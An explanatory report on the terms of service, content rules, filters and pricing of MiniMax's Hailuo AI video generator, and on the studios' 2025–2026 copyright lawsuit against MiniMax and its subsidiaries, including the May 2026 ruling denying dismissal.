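# MiniMax's Terms of Service and Content Rules for the Hailuo AI Video Generator

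## Hailuo AI, the companies behind it and the documents that govern its use

Hailuo AI is an online service that generates images and short videos. Users type a description, called a prompt, or upload a picture, and get back a clip a few seconds long. MiniMax, a Shanghai artificial intelligence company, runs it alongside its language models, its speech and music generators and the character-chat app Talkie. The international version is available at hailuoai.video and in a mobile app. A fair part of the public evidence about Hailuo AI's rules comes from *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery filed to begin a lawsuit over the service.

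MiniMax was founded in 2021. Its parent company, MiniMax Group Inc., was established in the Cayman Islands on June 30 of that year, and a Shanghai subsidiary discussed below was established on November 3, according to the *Definitions* in MiniMax Group Inc.'s draft listing document (2025). *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* (Liu, 2025) gives the founding month as December. The company listed in Hong Kong on January 9, 2026. Its 2025 revenue was $79.0 million, 73% of it from outside mainland China, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

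Hailuo AI brought in $17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025, roughly a third of MiniMax's total revenue. In the summary of its draft listing document, MiniMax counted 42.3 million registered accounts and activated devices for the service by the end of September, with an average of about 5.6 million active each month. Only about 311,000 users paid during those nine months, so most people use the service for free.

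### The models, 2024 to 2026

"Hailuo" is the name of the service and of most of the models that have powered it. According to MiniMax (2025), the company put up an informal demonstration page in late August 2024 with an early version of its video model, and the response from video makers led it to build a proper product, Hailuo Video 01. The company says people had made more than 370 million videos with it by June 2025.

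Hailuo 02 followed on June 18, 2025. MiniMax gave it three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor and four times as much training data, but did not name the sources of that data in the announcement. The model produced six- or ten-second clips, with the six-second clips available in up to 1080p high definition. It was the newest model when the studios sued.

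Six weeks after the complaint, on October 28, MiniMax (2025) launched Hailuo 2.3 and advertised more natural faces and finer "micro-expressions". It also introduced the Media Agent, a tool that picks the right model for a job and lets users upload their own images, videos or audio to work from. Both features, though harmless in themselves, make it easier to put a real person into a fake scene, so the rules on faces and voices matter more. By the end of 2025 users had made over 600 million videos with the company's models.

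The largest change came on July 31, 2026, with H3, also called Hailuo 3.0. That day, Eduardo Baptista reported for Reuters that the model takes text, images, video and audio as input and makes clips of up to 15 seconds in 2K resolution with stereo sound. It can also edit existing footage and transfer movements from one video to another. MiniMax said it would publish the model's weights within days, and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) confirms that H3 came out with open weights, meaning that anyone may download and run the model files within the limits of a licence. Hailuo users had previously been customers of a website, an app or a paid connection for software developers, but H3 let people use a Hailuo model without being MiniMax's customers.

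### What a subscription bought in September 2025

The studios described the price list in some detail because they wanted to show that MiniMax earns money from the clips they object to. Their account is hostile to the company, but they took the prices from its own subscription page, so there is little reason to doubt the numbers.

Hailuo AI had one free tier and five paid tiers, which ranged from $9.99 to $199.99 a month. Paying quarterly cut the monthly price by 40–43%, and paying yearly cut it by 47–49%. All users, including free ones, had to register, which on the website meant signing in with an existing Google or Apple account.

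Hailuo AI charges in credits. A new free account came with 500, which expired after three days if unused. A six-second video cost 25 credits, so the allowance covered 20 clips, or two minutes of footage. Images cost one credit each and the service made four per prompt by default, so the same 500 credits would cover 125 prompts. Once these credits were used or had expired, free users had to upgrade to generate anything more.

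The most expensive plan, the $199.99 "Max" plan, came with 20,000 credits a month, enough for 800 six-second clips, or 80 minutes of video, at about 25 cents a clip. Max subscribers could also keep generating with the 01 and 02 models in a slower mode, regardless of how many credits they had left.

Paying subscribers could also run several generations at once. Only they could remove the MiniMax logo that the service stamps on many of its images and videos. A clip without the logo may therefore still come from Hailuo AI, which makes its origin harder to trace.

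Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery also drew attention to the "Explore" page on MiniMax's own website. MiniMax publicly shows copies of subscribers' generated videos there, in addition to delivering the videos to the subscribers who requested them.

These prices and allowances may be quite different by late 2026. MiniMax was already giving out daily free trial credits when it launched Hailuo 2.3 the following month.

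### Who builds the models and who takes the payment

The studios named three defendants: MiniMax, Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology Co. Ltd. (SXJT) and Nanonoble Pte. Ltd. (Nanonoble). They seemed unsure how the three were related. They alleged that MiniMax is a division or subsidiary of SXJT, or perhaps just a name under which SXJT does business. They made this allegation "on information and belief", which means they thought it was true but could not yet prove it.

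The studios had the ownership backwards. The listing document's *Definitions* section lists SXJT as a wholly owned subsidiary of MiniMax Group Inc., the Cayman Islands parent. The mistake is understandable, since the studios filed in September 2025 and MiniMax did not publish its listing papers until December.

SXJT researches and develops the models in China, and it applied for the American trademark on "MiniMax". Nanonoble, a Singapore company that MiniMax also owns outright, deals with the customers. According to the studios, Apple's App Store lists Nanonoble as the developer of the Hailuo app, the payment page on the Hailuo website shows subscription money going to Nanonoble, and Nanonoble applied for the American trademark on "Hailuo".

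This arrangement is common among firms that sell abroad, but users tend to miss that the company that built the model may not be a party to their contract, and so may not be bound by it. For example, the AI Agent Index's *MiniMax Agent* entry, part of a survey hosted at MIT, lists SXJT as the legal entity responsible for MiniMax Agent, a sister product that carries out multi-step computer tasks. But a paying user of MiniMax Agent has no contract with SXJT. The *MiniMax Subscription Service Terms* (MiniMax, 2025), updated on September 12 of that year, are an agreement between the user and Nanonoble. A dissatisfied subscriber would thus be pursuing the Singapore company, whose total liability the terms limit to what the user paid in the previous twelve months. Nanonoble is also "the Company" in a privacy policy for apps and websites that MiniMax (2025) updated in December.

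These documents make it likely that Hailuo subscribers are in the same position, although none of them is the Hailuo contract and their clauses should not be read into it. The payment page also supports this conclusion, as does a clause that the studios quoted from Hailuo AI's own terms. It requires users to bring any lawsuit in the federal courts of the United States or the courts of Singapore, and does not include the courts of Shanghai, where MiniMax has its headquarters.

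### Terms, policies, filters and licences

People who ask what Hailuo AI "allows" may be asking about any of four different things.

The *terms of service* are the contract between the user and the company. They cover who owns the results, what the user promises not to do, which courts hear a dispute and when the company may close an account. A *content policy* lists what users may not make, such as sexual images of real people. Companies may include it in the terms or publish it separately, and breaking it usually counts as breaking the contract.

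A *filter* is software that blocks a prompt, an uploaded image or a finished clip, regardless of the contract's terms. A company might forbid videos of celebrities but have no filter that recognises them, or its filter might reject an innocent prompt because of a single word. This gap between the contract and the filter is central to the dispute over Hailuo AI. The studios alleged that MiniMax already had technical measures against violence and nudity and could have added similar ones for their characters.

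A *model licence* covers people who download a model and run it on their own machines. Their use does not pass through the filters on MiniMax's servers, so only the licence and ordinary law restrict it. The licence for H3 is the MiniMax H3 Community License of August 2026 (the H3 licence), which does not govern the hosted service. People who use the website are bound by the Hailuo AI terms, a separate document linked from MiniMax's *Terms of Service* (2026), the common terms for all its products. Software developers who use the same models through MiniMax's Open Platform are bound by different terms.

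The terms *output* and *likeness* recur in all these documents and in the lawsuit. *Output* is an image or video that the service generates for a user. A *likeness* is a real person's recognisable face, body or voice. Likeness and copyright are separate issues, though one clip can raise both. Disney owns the character of Darth Vader, so a video of him in mask and helmet raises a copyright issue. A video of a living politician giving a speech that never took place raises a likeness issue, and may involve no copyright owner.

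American copyright law also distinguishes *direct infringement*, which is copying a protected work oneself, from *secondary infringement*, which is being liable for copying by others, for example by encouraging it. When a subscriber types "Darth Vader" and gets a clip of the character, one can argue that MiniMax made the copy, or that the subscriber made it with MiniMax's help. The studios pleaded both direct and secondary infringement. Terms of service can't settle that argument, even if they make the user responsible, because Disney never agreed to them.

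Hailuo AI's terms of service (the "Hailuo terms") would answer most questions about the service, but this report was written without their full text. The page that hosts them was inaccessible during research, and no copy from another address was used. The report relies instead on court filings that quote the terms, MiniMax's other published documents and news reporting, which may not cover every clause.

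Quotations in a lawsuit need some care because one side chose them. For instance, to help them argue that MiniMax had accepted the reach of American courts, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery quoted its statement that American and international copyright law protects Hailuo AI. They had much less reason to quote a clause that helped MiniMax. The quotations are good evidence that those words were in the terms in September 2025, but readers can infer little from them about the rest of the document or the current terms.

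People who look for the terms with a search engine can also be misled by other websites that use the models' names, including "Hailuo 02" and "Hailuo 2.3". One, titled *MiniMax Hailuo 2.3 AI Video Generator*, presents itself as a place to make videos with the model, but its address is not the one MiniMax gives for Hailuo AI. Any terms on such a site are a contract with whoever runs it and are not evidence of what MiniMax permits.

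## What is known of the rules for users in 2025: ownership, likeness and prohibited content

The September 2025 complaint is the best source for the wording of the Hailuo terms, but the studios quote or describe the terms in only a few places in its 119 pages. The complaint omits much of what a user would want to know.

### The clauses that the studios cited

The terms allow lawsuits "arising out of, or related to" the terms or the website only in the American federal courts or the courts of Singapore. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery treated this clause as MiniMax's consent to being sued in America. The court has since held that the defendants are subject to American jurisdiction, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case note *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026).

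The clause offers an ordinary user less than it seems to. American federal courts hear claims under federal law, such as copyright claims, but a plain contract claim against a foreign company normally has to come from an American and be worth more than $75,000, many times the price of a year on even the most expensive Hailuo plan. The clause does not list state courts, which include small-claims courts, so someone who wants a refund would probably have to sue in Singapore. However, the studios' quotation ends in an ellipsis, so exceptions may follow, and consumer law in some places, such as the European Union, often lets people sue at home whatever they agreed to.

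The statement that American and international law protects Hailuo AI refers to the service itself, such as the software, site and branding, and warns users against copying them. The quoted words are not a claim to users' clips.

Third, the studios allege that MiniMax trains its models on clips it has already made for subscribers. They plead this "on information and belief" and say they base it on the terms of use, but they don't quote the wording, which makes this the weakest of the three points. The clause might mention training outright, or it might be a broader permission that the studios' lawyers interpret as covering training. If they are right, a user's clip, including any face in it, could be used to train the next model. The studios don't say in the complaint whether users could refuse, whether paid plans were different or whether MiniMax treated uploaded pictures the same way.

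### Who owns a clip and who may use it

The question of who owns a video has four parts: whether the contract gives the clip to the user or to MiniMax, whether the user may sell it, whether MiniMax may reuse it even if the user owns it, and whether copyright exists in the clip at all. Without copyright, other people are free to copy a clip that the user "owns."

There is no known rule on who owns the clips that users generate. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery quote no clause that assigns outputs to anyone. The watermark proves very little about ownership, even though only paying users could remove it. It is advertising, so paying to remove it does not transfer ownership, and MiniMax doesn't own a clip just because the logo is still on it. The logo also doesn't show that anyone has cleared the clip's contents. The studios complained that the "MiniMax" and "Hailuo AI" logos mislead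 users into thinking that the studios had authorised clips of their characters.

It is also unknown whether users could sell their clips. The closest rule is in the subscription terms of September 12, 2025, in which MiniMax forbids users to obtain or use credits "for profit" or for "other non-personal purposes". This is probably aimed at people who trade in credits, because MiniMax states in the same paragraph that credits are not a currency, but a broader reading would stop a freelancer from spending credits on a client's advert. It isn't clear that these terms bind Hailuo subscribers, because they cover "MiniMax paid products and services" in general, never mention Hailuo AI, and are published on the MiniMax Agent website.

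In the same document MiniMax disclaims any warranty of "non-infringement", so it does not promise that the services do not infringe other people's rights. This disclaimer, too, may not be part of the Hailuo contract. But a user planning to sell clips would want such a promise, because Hailuo AI has generated videos containing other companies' intellectual property when users had not asked for it.

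Broadcast's *Minimax's Hailuo.ai tool created videos with what appears to be logos* reports one such case from when the tool was new. Michael Wilkinson runs Marvellous Machines, which makes technology for television game shows, and had been experimenting with the service. Three of his clips had what looked like the logos of ITV, Channel 4 and Channel 5 in the top left corner, though none of the prompts mentioned a broadcaster. A borrowed costume or set design may be harder to spot than a channel logo, and a user could sell a clip containing one without having typed anything suspicious.

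MiniMax's own reuse of users' work is better documented because it was public. The Explore page displayed users' clips along with the prompts behind them. The studios objected because this invited people to make similar clips. It also affects users who don't generate the studios' characters. A prompt can reveal a client's unreleased product or a private joke about a colleague, and some people regard their prompts as the skilled part of the work. The complaint doesn't explain how MiniMax chose the clips, whether users could keep theirs off the page or whether paying users were treated differently.

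MiniMax also promoted Hailuo AI on Instagram with clips credited jointly to its own account and individual creators. These look like collaborations, and one creator's post was labeled "paid partnership", so they are weak evidence of what MiniMax could do with an ordinary subscriber's work.

Terms of service can't settle the last question, whether copyright exists in a clip. American law requires a human author, so the answer depends on how much of the clip came from the user. The user writes the prompt, and the defendants have argued in court that users select the content of each output, according to MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026). Taken alone, these points would give users a decent claim to authorship.

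Hailuo AI's Prompt Optimizer, which is on by default, rewrites the user's prompt in more detail before the model receives it. SlashGear's *What Exactly Is Minimax's Hailuo AI & Is It Safe To Use?* reports that clips were choppier and less realistic with the feature turned off, so many users have a reason to leave it on. The studios also noticed that the outputs often contained backgrounds, costumes and accessories that the prompt had never specified. A user who typed eight words and left the optimizer on would struggle to claim authorship of those details.

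### The Content Standards and the filter

The Hailuo terms include a list called the "Content Standards". According to Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, MiniMax prohibits material that is "sexually explicit or pornographic", that promotes violence or illegal activity, or that is "defamatory, obscene, indecent, offensive". The word "offensive" could cover a good deal of satire, depending on who judges it. MiniMax also discloses in the terms that it automatically blocks "some content". That phrase doesn't specify how much, so a user can't assume that a clip complies with the standards just because the filter let it through.

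The studios wrote that when a subscriber asks for violence or nudity, the service replies, "Generation failed because content violated Community Guidelines," and they included a screenshot. The terms refer instead to "Content Standards", and it is unclear whether these are the same document. Users also can't tell from the message which rule the prompt broke.

Later in the complaint, the studios assert that MiniMax's existing measures also block requests for defamatory or obscene material and for "material for use in political campaigns". This claim calls for more caution because their example of a refusal concerns only violence and nudity. Software can learn to detect nudity, but a video filter has no good way to tell whether a statement about somebody is false, which it would need to do to detect defamation. The list also closely resembles the Content Standards, so the studios may have been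 describing written rules as if they were working filters. They had a motive to do so, because they wanted MiniMax to add filters for their characters and it helped their case to show that the company already had many others. The quoted phrase about political campaigns is the only evidence of any rule on campaign material.

None of the quoted standards mentions children. A sexual video of a child would break the rule on sexual content and the criminal law of most countries, but the quotations don't show whether MiniMax had a specific rule against such videos or a procedure for reporting them.

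### Sexual videos of real people

The Content Standards ban sexually explicit clips of anyone, so a fake sexual video of a real person would break them with or without a separate rule on consent. How well MiniMax enforced the ban matters more, but the evidence on this is poor.

404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* reports that several video generators, mostly from Chinese companies, lacked basic safeguards. People in online communities used them to turn a single photograph of someone into a short pornographic clip. Most of the clips came from mainstream tools whose makers had millions of dollars in venture capital. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies synthetic media, told 404 Media that the companies needed safeguards against such requests and that filtering the finished output was already relatively standard.

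That finding covers a group of companies and doesn't by itself prove that any one of them is at fault. CyberMaterial's *AI Tools Fuel Nonconsensual Porn Creation*, a secondhand summary of the problem, does name Hailuo as a widely used tool. But it describes Hailuo as specialising in videos where people undress or engage in explicit acts, which is plainly wrong, since Hailuo is a general-purpose video generator. The summary may have garbled a statement about what some users were making. It can reasonably be read as a report that people misused Hailuo AI to make such videos, on an unknown scale. The studios' screenshot doesn't contradict this, because a filter can refuse one request for nudity and allow another.

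The obvious study to consult, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), doesn't include Hailuo. It covers ten families of video models that anyone could download, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It counts how often each family turned up in sexual and non-sexual searches on Reddit and on CivitAI, a site where people share modified models. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 94% of the sexual videos in the CivitAI video count, but also for 91% of the non-sexual ones, so much of its share of the sexual videos reflects its overall popularity.

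MiniMax had not released Hailuo's video models for download in 2025, so the study did not cover them. Their absence from the results is not evidence that the service was safe. Kamachee and colleagues do describe safeguards a company can use when it keeps a model on its own servers. For its DALL-E 2 image generator in 2022, OpenAI reported filtering prompts for explicit content and celebrity names, checking the finished images and suspending suspicious users. It is not known which of these measures MiniMax used, beyond blocking some nudity and violence.

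### Real faces and political images

A fake video of a real person can do harm without being sexual or violent. The studios quote no clause about likeness, but they had little reason to, since their case concerns characters they own. The ban on "defamatory" material would cover a video that spreads a damaging falsehood about someone, but it might not cover a harmless joke or an advert in which a stranger appears to recommend a product. It is unknown whether the Hailuo terms required the consent of the person shown.

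In practice the service accepted photographs of real people. SlashGear's reporter uploaded one of herself beside Loch Ness and asked for a clip in which she took off her bag, jumped into the water and swam away. The result was convincing, although the bag vanished. She was entitled to use her own picture, but she does not mention the service checking whose it was.

She also uploaded a picture of Mickey Mouse and got a video "with no problem", even though Hailuo claimed to respect copyright. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the earliest Mickey cartoons entered the public domain in the United States in 2024 and the article doesn't specify which version she used.

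Hailuo also generated videos of celebrities. Osawa reports in *Chinese Apps Notch Early Wins in AI Video* that Hailuo clips of the chef Gordon Ramsay making a mess in a kitchen went viral in the United States on TikTok, Instagram and X. At that time, therefore, MiniMax either had no filter for famous faces or had one that didn't work on him.

Hailuo AI refused uploads of images of Xi Jinping, China's president, according to All Global News' *Chinese AI Video Startup Blocks Sensitive Images*, which retells a test by the technology site TechCrunch. The test was mainly about another Chinese company, Sand AI, which also blocked pictures of the Tiananmen Square protests, the Taiwanese flag and symbols of Hong Kong's democracy movement. Hailuo seems to have been more permissive. CryptoCap's *AI Censorship Uncovers Troubling Restrictions at China's Sand AI*, another retelling, says Hailuo reportedly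 allowed images of Tiananmen Square. Both accounts are secondhand, and the claim about Tiananmen is less certain than the one about Xi.

CryptoCap connects these blocks to a 2023 Chinese law against AI content that damages national unity and "social harmony". The quoted Content Standards don't mention Chinese politics, so a user in Ohio who uploaded a news photograph of Xi could be blocked under a rule that, judging by the quotations, isn't in the contract.

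The Xi block shows that MiniMax could stop some uploads because of who was in them. The method may have been crude. If it only matched uploads against a list of known photographs, for example, it would be much less useful to a private person than software that recognises faces. MiniMax may also have added the block after the Ramsay clips spread, and may later have extended it to other people, but Xi is the only protected person mentioned in these accounts.

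## The Hollywood studios' lawsuit and the ruling of May 2026

On September 16, 2025, twelve companies from Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, SXJT and Nanonoble in the federal court for the Central District of California (case 2:25-cv-08768). MiniMax could refuse a photograph of Xi Jinping, so it could presumably have refused a request for Darth Vader, and the studios made a similar argument. The lawsuit is the main public test of how MiniMax polices other people's intellectual property on Hailuo AI. It has not reached a trial, so the studios' claims about MiniMax's conduct are still allegations, though the studios support many of them with screenshots.

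### What the studios typed and what they got

Most of the evidence about Hailuo's output is a long series of prompts, each with a screenshot of the result beside an official picture of the character. The prompts are very short. "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced a video of Yoda, and "Minions", "Kung Fu Panda" and "The Boss Baby" were enough on their own. Others describe a simple scene, such as Darth Vader and Yoda having a drink together at a table. The studios' examples cover Star Wars, Marvel, Pixar, The Simpsons, DC Comics, Looney Tunes, Shrek and many others. The studios don't mention any refusals, although they would have had little reason to.

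Every one of these prompts names a character or a film, so the screenshots are good evidence that Hailuo AI gave people the characters they asked for, but little evidence of how often characters appear when users don't ask for them. They also suggest that Hailuo AI lacked a basic filter, since a list of forbidden names would have caught nearly all of the prompts. A determined user could still have avoided the name by describing the character, for example as a bald green ogre with trumpet-shaped ears.

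The studios have much less evidence about training. They allege "on information and belief" that MiniMax downloaded their works with scraping tools, possibly from pirate sites, then cleaned and reformatted the copies and trained Hailuo AI on them. They infer this mainly from the outputs. The inference is reasonable, since a model is unlikely to draw the dragon Toothless accurately unless its training data included pictures of him, but those pictures could have come from trailers, posters or fan art as well as whole films. The studios also argue that the model contains "copies" in the legal sense, because it can reproduce the characters on demand. They expect to get details of the training in discovery, when each side has to hand over documents.

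### MiniMax's own advertising

The advertising is harder for MiniMax to explain away because it didn't come from prompts written by the studios' lawyers. In November 2024, Hailuo's official YouTube channel posted a video called "Superheroes will heal your soul", with Deadpool, Batman, Iron Man, Wonder Woman and many others. MiniMax's WeChat account promoted the service with a Minion, Buzz Lightyear and Frozen's Olaf. A Minions clip on Hailuo's Instagram got more than 18,600 likes.

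The most damaging example is an Instagram post of May 19, 2025, which carried a "paid partnership" label naming Hailuo AI. Viewers are told to open the app and "just type what you want", and see someone enter "Spider-man and Supergirl kissing in the park" in the prompt box. After a short wait, the two characters appear, kissing in front of a lake. At the end, viewers are urged to download the app. Spider-Man belongs to Disney and Supergirl to Warner Bros. Discovery, so it is unlikely that anyone had licensed the scene.

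A creator made that post, and the studios don't show whether MiniMax saw the prompt beforehand. But MiniMax's own accounts were publishing similar material, so it is difficult to blame the post on one careless contractor.

### The argument about filters

The studios argue that MiniMax could filter out their characters. They cite its existing blocks on violence and nudity as evidence that it can stop a generation, and the Prompt Optimizer as evidence that it can change a request. They also say that other AI services refuse prompts likely to produce protected characters, or check a finished image before showing it to the user. The studios say their lawyers wrote to MiniMax on August 27, 2025, naming about fifty characters, but got no substantive reply, and that Hailuo AI went on producing the characters. They conclude from all this that the infringement was wilful.

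This argument is strong on the whole, but two steps need care. Only twenty days passed between the letter and the lawsuit, which is not long to build and test a filter for fifty characters, though it is plenty of time to answer a letter or delete some Instagram posts. The studios also don't name the services they compare favorably with MiniMax's, so nobody can check from the complaint how well those services' filters worked.

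In a later test in 2026, the start-up VN.ai, which checks generative AI for copyright problems, tried 15 popular models, according to Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian retelling of an article in Deadline. All 15 produced protected characters at least once even when the user had not named them, so the available filters clearly don't catch everything. But ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5 improved noticeably after Hollywood studios sent formal demands, which supports the claim that a developer can reduce the problem if it wants to.

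In the same VN.ai test, MiniMax's H3 broke "brand safety" standards in 55% of cases when given a picture to animate, putting well-known characters into scenes of violence, drug use and the like. The image generator Midjourney did so in 37% of cases, but it was given text prompts, so the two figures aren't really comparable. VN.ai also has a commercial interest in finding violations. It is unclear whether VN.ai tested H3 on MiniMax's website, where any filters would apply, or ran the downloadable version.

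### What the studios want

The studios ask for their losses plus MiniMax's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. A copyright owner can claim statutory damages without proving what it lost. The amount depends on the number of works infringed, so a thousand videos based on one film would count as one work. The total can't be calculated because the studios describe their lists of works as incomplete, but 500 works at the maximum rate would come to $75 million, nearly as much as MiniMax's revenue for 2025.

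The studios' other request, which may matter more to users, is for an order that stops MiniMax from offering Hailuo AI "without appropriate copyright protection measures". If the court grants it, MiniMax would need a filter for characters to run the service in the United States, whatever the Hailuo terms say.

### A slow start

The case was nearly dismissed before anyone had argued it. On December 19, 2025, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. noted that more than 90 days had passed without proof that the studios had formally delivered the complaint to MiniMax. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tells Studios to Serve AI-Copyright Suit or Face Dismissal* (2025) reports that he gave them until December 29 to respond and would treat silence as consent to dismissal. Dismissal would have been embarrassing, but the studios could have filed again.

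The studios replied that they had hired specialists in Singapore and China, who told them that delivery could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. They also argued that the delay did not require dismissal, and the federal rules do exempt delivery in a foreign country from the 90-day limit. The studios went ahead with delivery under the Hague Convention, a treaty on sending court papers abroad, and Blumenfeld set a status conference for May 8, 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. The defendants' lawyers appeared in the case in April.

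### The defence

SXJT and Nanonoble asked the court to dismiss the case and made some serious arguments for doing so. They also wrote that it was "ironic" that a lawsuit about artificial intelligence was "entirely artificial", a line that Law360's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* quoted on April 13.

The two companies first argued that the court lacked jurisdiction, since both are based in Asia and an American court can't hear a case against a foreign company just because Americans can open its website. SXJT had a stronger case for this than Nanonoble, because Nanonoble deals with the customers. The argument was in tension with the forum clause in the Hailuo terms, which allows lawsuits in American federal courts. But that clause was written for disputes with users, and it does not obviously cover a copyright claim by a film studio.

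The defendants also argued that the studios, which had registered films and television series, had not plausibly alleged valid, registered copyrights in the characters apart from those works. This argument is central to the case. No Star Wars film contains the scene in which Vader and Yoda share a drink, so a clip of it doesn't copy any particular footage. If the studios own only the films, it is much harder to say what the clip infringes.

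Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) describes three of Nanonoble's arguments about infringement itself. Nanonoble argued that the training took place outside the United States, and that American copyright law generally doesn't reach copying done abroad. It also argued that the studios relied mainly on 52 videos their own lawyers had made, and that a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright. Its third argument was that the Supreme Court had just narrowed secondary liability in a case record companies brought against Cox Communications, an internet provider, over its customers' music piracy.

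The point about the 52 videos has some merit, because a lawyer who orders a clip of Darth Vader on Disney's behalf has arguably given Disney's permission for that clip. The English judge in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* had similar doubts, and distinguished images a claimant makes for the lawsuit from those ordinary users make "in the wild". But the studios also had evidence from ordinary users. Aaron Moss, who writes the site Copyright Lately, pointed to the subscribers' Instagram videos in the complaint and to other people's posts on Reddit, TikTok and YouTube. The posts include a Batman clip in a Hailuo forum on Reddit and a YouTube video of Superman rescuing a girl from a California fire.

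The defendants' strongest argument probably concerns where the training took place. If all the copying for training happened in China, the American case might be limited to the outputs and the advertising, though the studios would still have substantial claims.

### Judge Blumenfeld's order

Blumenfeld rejected all of it on May 22, 2026, a week before the hearing date given in AI Law Wiki's *News Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* (2026). He wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement", as quoted in MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

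On jurisdiction, Loeb & Loeb explain that no single American state had general authority over the defendants, so the judge looked at their contacts with the country as a whole. He found that the application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough. There is some logic to this, since a company that seeks legal protection for its name in the United States should not be surprised to be sued there. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a short summary of the ruling, gives the same basis and attributes the trademark filings to SXJT. Neither account mentions the forum clause in the Hailuo terms, so the clause seems to have played little or no part, although a summary can leave out a supporting reason.

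Loeb & Loeb describe the finding as "prima facie", meaning the studios had shown enough to get past this stage. The defendants may be able to contest the facts later.

Judge Blumenfeld rejected the argument about characters, citing *DC Comics v. Towle*, an earlier appeals court decision about replicas of the Batmobile. That decision held that copyright protects not only a work as a whole but also its "sufficiently distinctive" elements, such as comic book characters. Blumenfeld found that the studios had identified dozens of characters that met this test. An invented scene can therefore infringe if the character in it is distinctive enough.

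He also accepted the lawyers' clips as evidence, finding that they made it plausible that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted". That wording suggests a way round Nanonoble's objection, because a clip can be evidence of what other users get even if the clip itself doesn't infringe. The images in his order included one of R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026).

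The claim about training also survived. Loeb & Loeb report no reasoning from the judge about where the training took place, so the defendants will probably raise that question again.

### Why the advertising mattered so much

A company isn't normally liable for copyright infringement just because some customers misuse its product. The Supreme Court protected the makers of video recorders on that basis in 1984. But in 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company, for inducement, which means promoting a product as a way to infringe. A business that does this is responsible for the infringement that follows.

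Blumenfeld applied the same idea to Hailuo AI. He found that the defendants had allegedly taken active steps to encourage infringement, by using the studios' characters to advertise what the service could do. An advert that shows people how to order a video of Spider-Man and Supergirl fits that description very closely.

The *Cox* decision makes the adverts more useful to the studios. They had also argued that MiniMax knew about the infringement from their letter and failed to act, which is close to the kind of claim *Cox* made harder to win. But in August 2026 they told the court in their separate lawsuit against Midjourney that *Cox* still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. If they are right, a service with no character filter and discreet marketing would be in a much safer position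 than MiniMax.

MiniMax has not lost the case. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. Blumenfeld has not found that MiniMax infringed anything, that its training was illegal or that it must install a filter. The defendants can still dispute the facts and argue fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

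### Nanonoble turns the terms on the studios

In counterclaims reported on June 5, 2026, Nanonoble argued that the studios are bound by Hailuo AI's terms. It said that the studios' lawyers and investigators had accepted the terms when they signed in to make their test clips, and that they were acting for the studios (MLex, *Nanonoble says it's shieled from movie studios' US copyright claims*, 2026).

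The counterclaims also set out users' obligations under the terms, in a passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use* (2026). Prompts and outputs must not infringe intellectual property or violate other people's legal rights. Users must not do anything that "may harm the Company" or expose it to liability. Each user must also "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" Nanonoble against any claim "arising out of or relating to" that user's use of the tool. Indemnifying a company means covering its losses, so if the studios won damages, Nanonoble would ask them to cover that amount.

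The blog notes that the studios might then even lose money by winning. The blogger had not seen such a counterclaim in an AI copyright case before and took it seriously. But there are two reasons to doubt that it could cancel out the whole case. The studios are also suing over training and advertising, neither of which depended on what their lawyers typed in 2025. American courts are also often reluctant to let a company pass on the cost of deliberate wrongdoing, which the studios accuse MiniMax of.

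In their answer, the studios repeatedly deny that the terms "are enforceable here" and list many defences. They could have argued that making copies as evidence for a lawsuit is fair use. The blog suggests that this would have been awkward, because they would have been defending the same clips they were citing as examples of infringement.

Neither side has been very consistent about the contract. The studios relied on its forum clause when they sued but now deny that the terms can be enforced against them. Nanonoble disputed the court's authority despite that clause, then relied on the same terms before the judge.

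The counterclaims establish that the Hailuo terms prohibit infringing prompts and outputs, which the studios' complaint left open. Nanonoble says this rule and the duty to indemnify apply to everyone. The company is unlikely to pursue a teenager over a Minions video, but a business that uses Hailuo clips in its advertising has more reason to take the clause seriously. If the same rule was already in force in May 2025, the paid Instagram post encouraged people to break it.

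The studios' answer, which the blog reported on June 29, 2026, is the latest known step in the case. No settlement, trial or final judgment seems to have been reported by early December.

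## The common terms and the H3 licence of 2026

In April 2026, while the first ruling in the studios' case was still pending, MiniMax updated the common terms, the general contract for all its products. They contain almost no rules about what people may generate and mostly explain which of MiniMax's other documents applies to whom. That became harder to work out in August, when people could use the same video model through a hosted service or download it.

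### One account, several contracts

A single MiniMax account may give access to some or all of the company's services. The common terms link to separate terms for the Open Platform, Agent, the audio services and Hailuo video. People accept the common terms when they create an account, and a product's terms when they use that product. Someone who signs up to make voice-overs and later tries making a video therefore agrees to the Hailuo terms, possibly without noticing.

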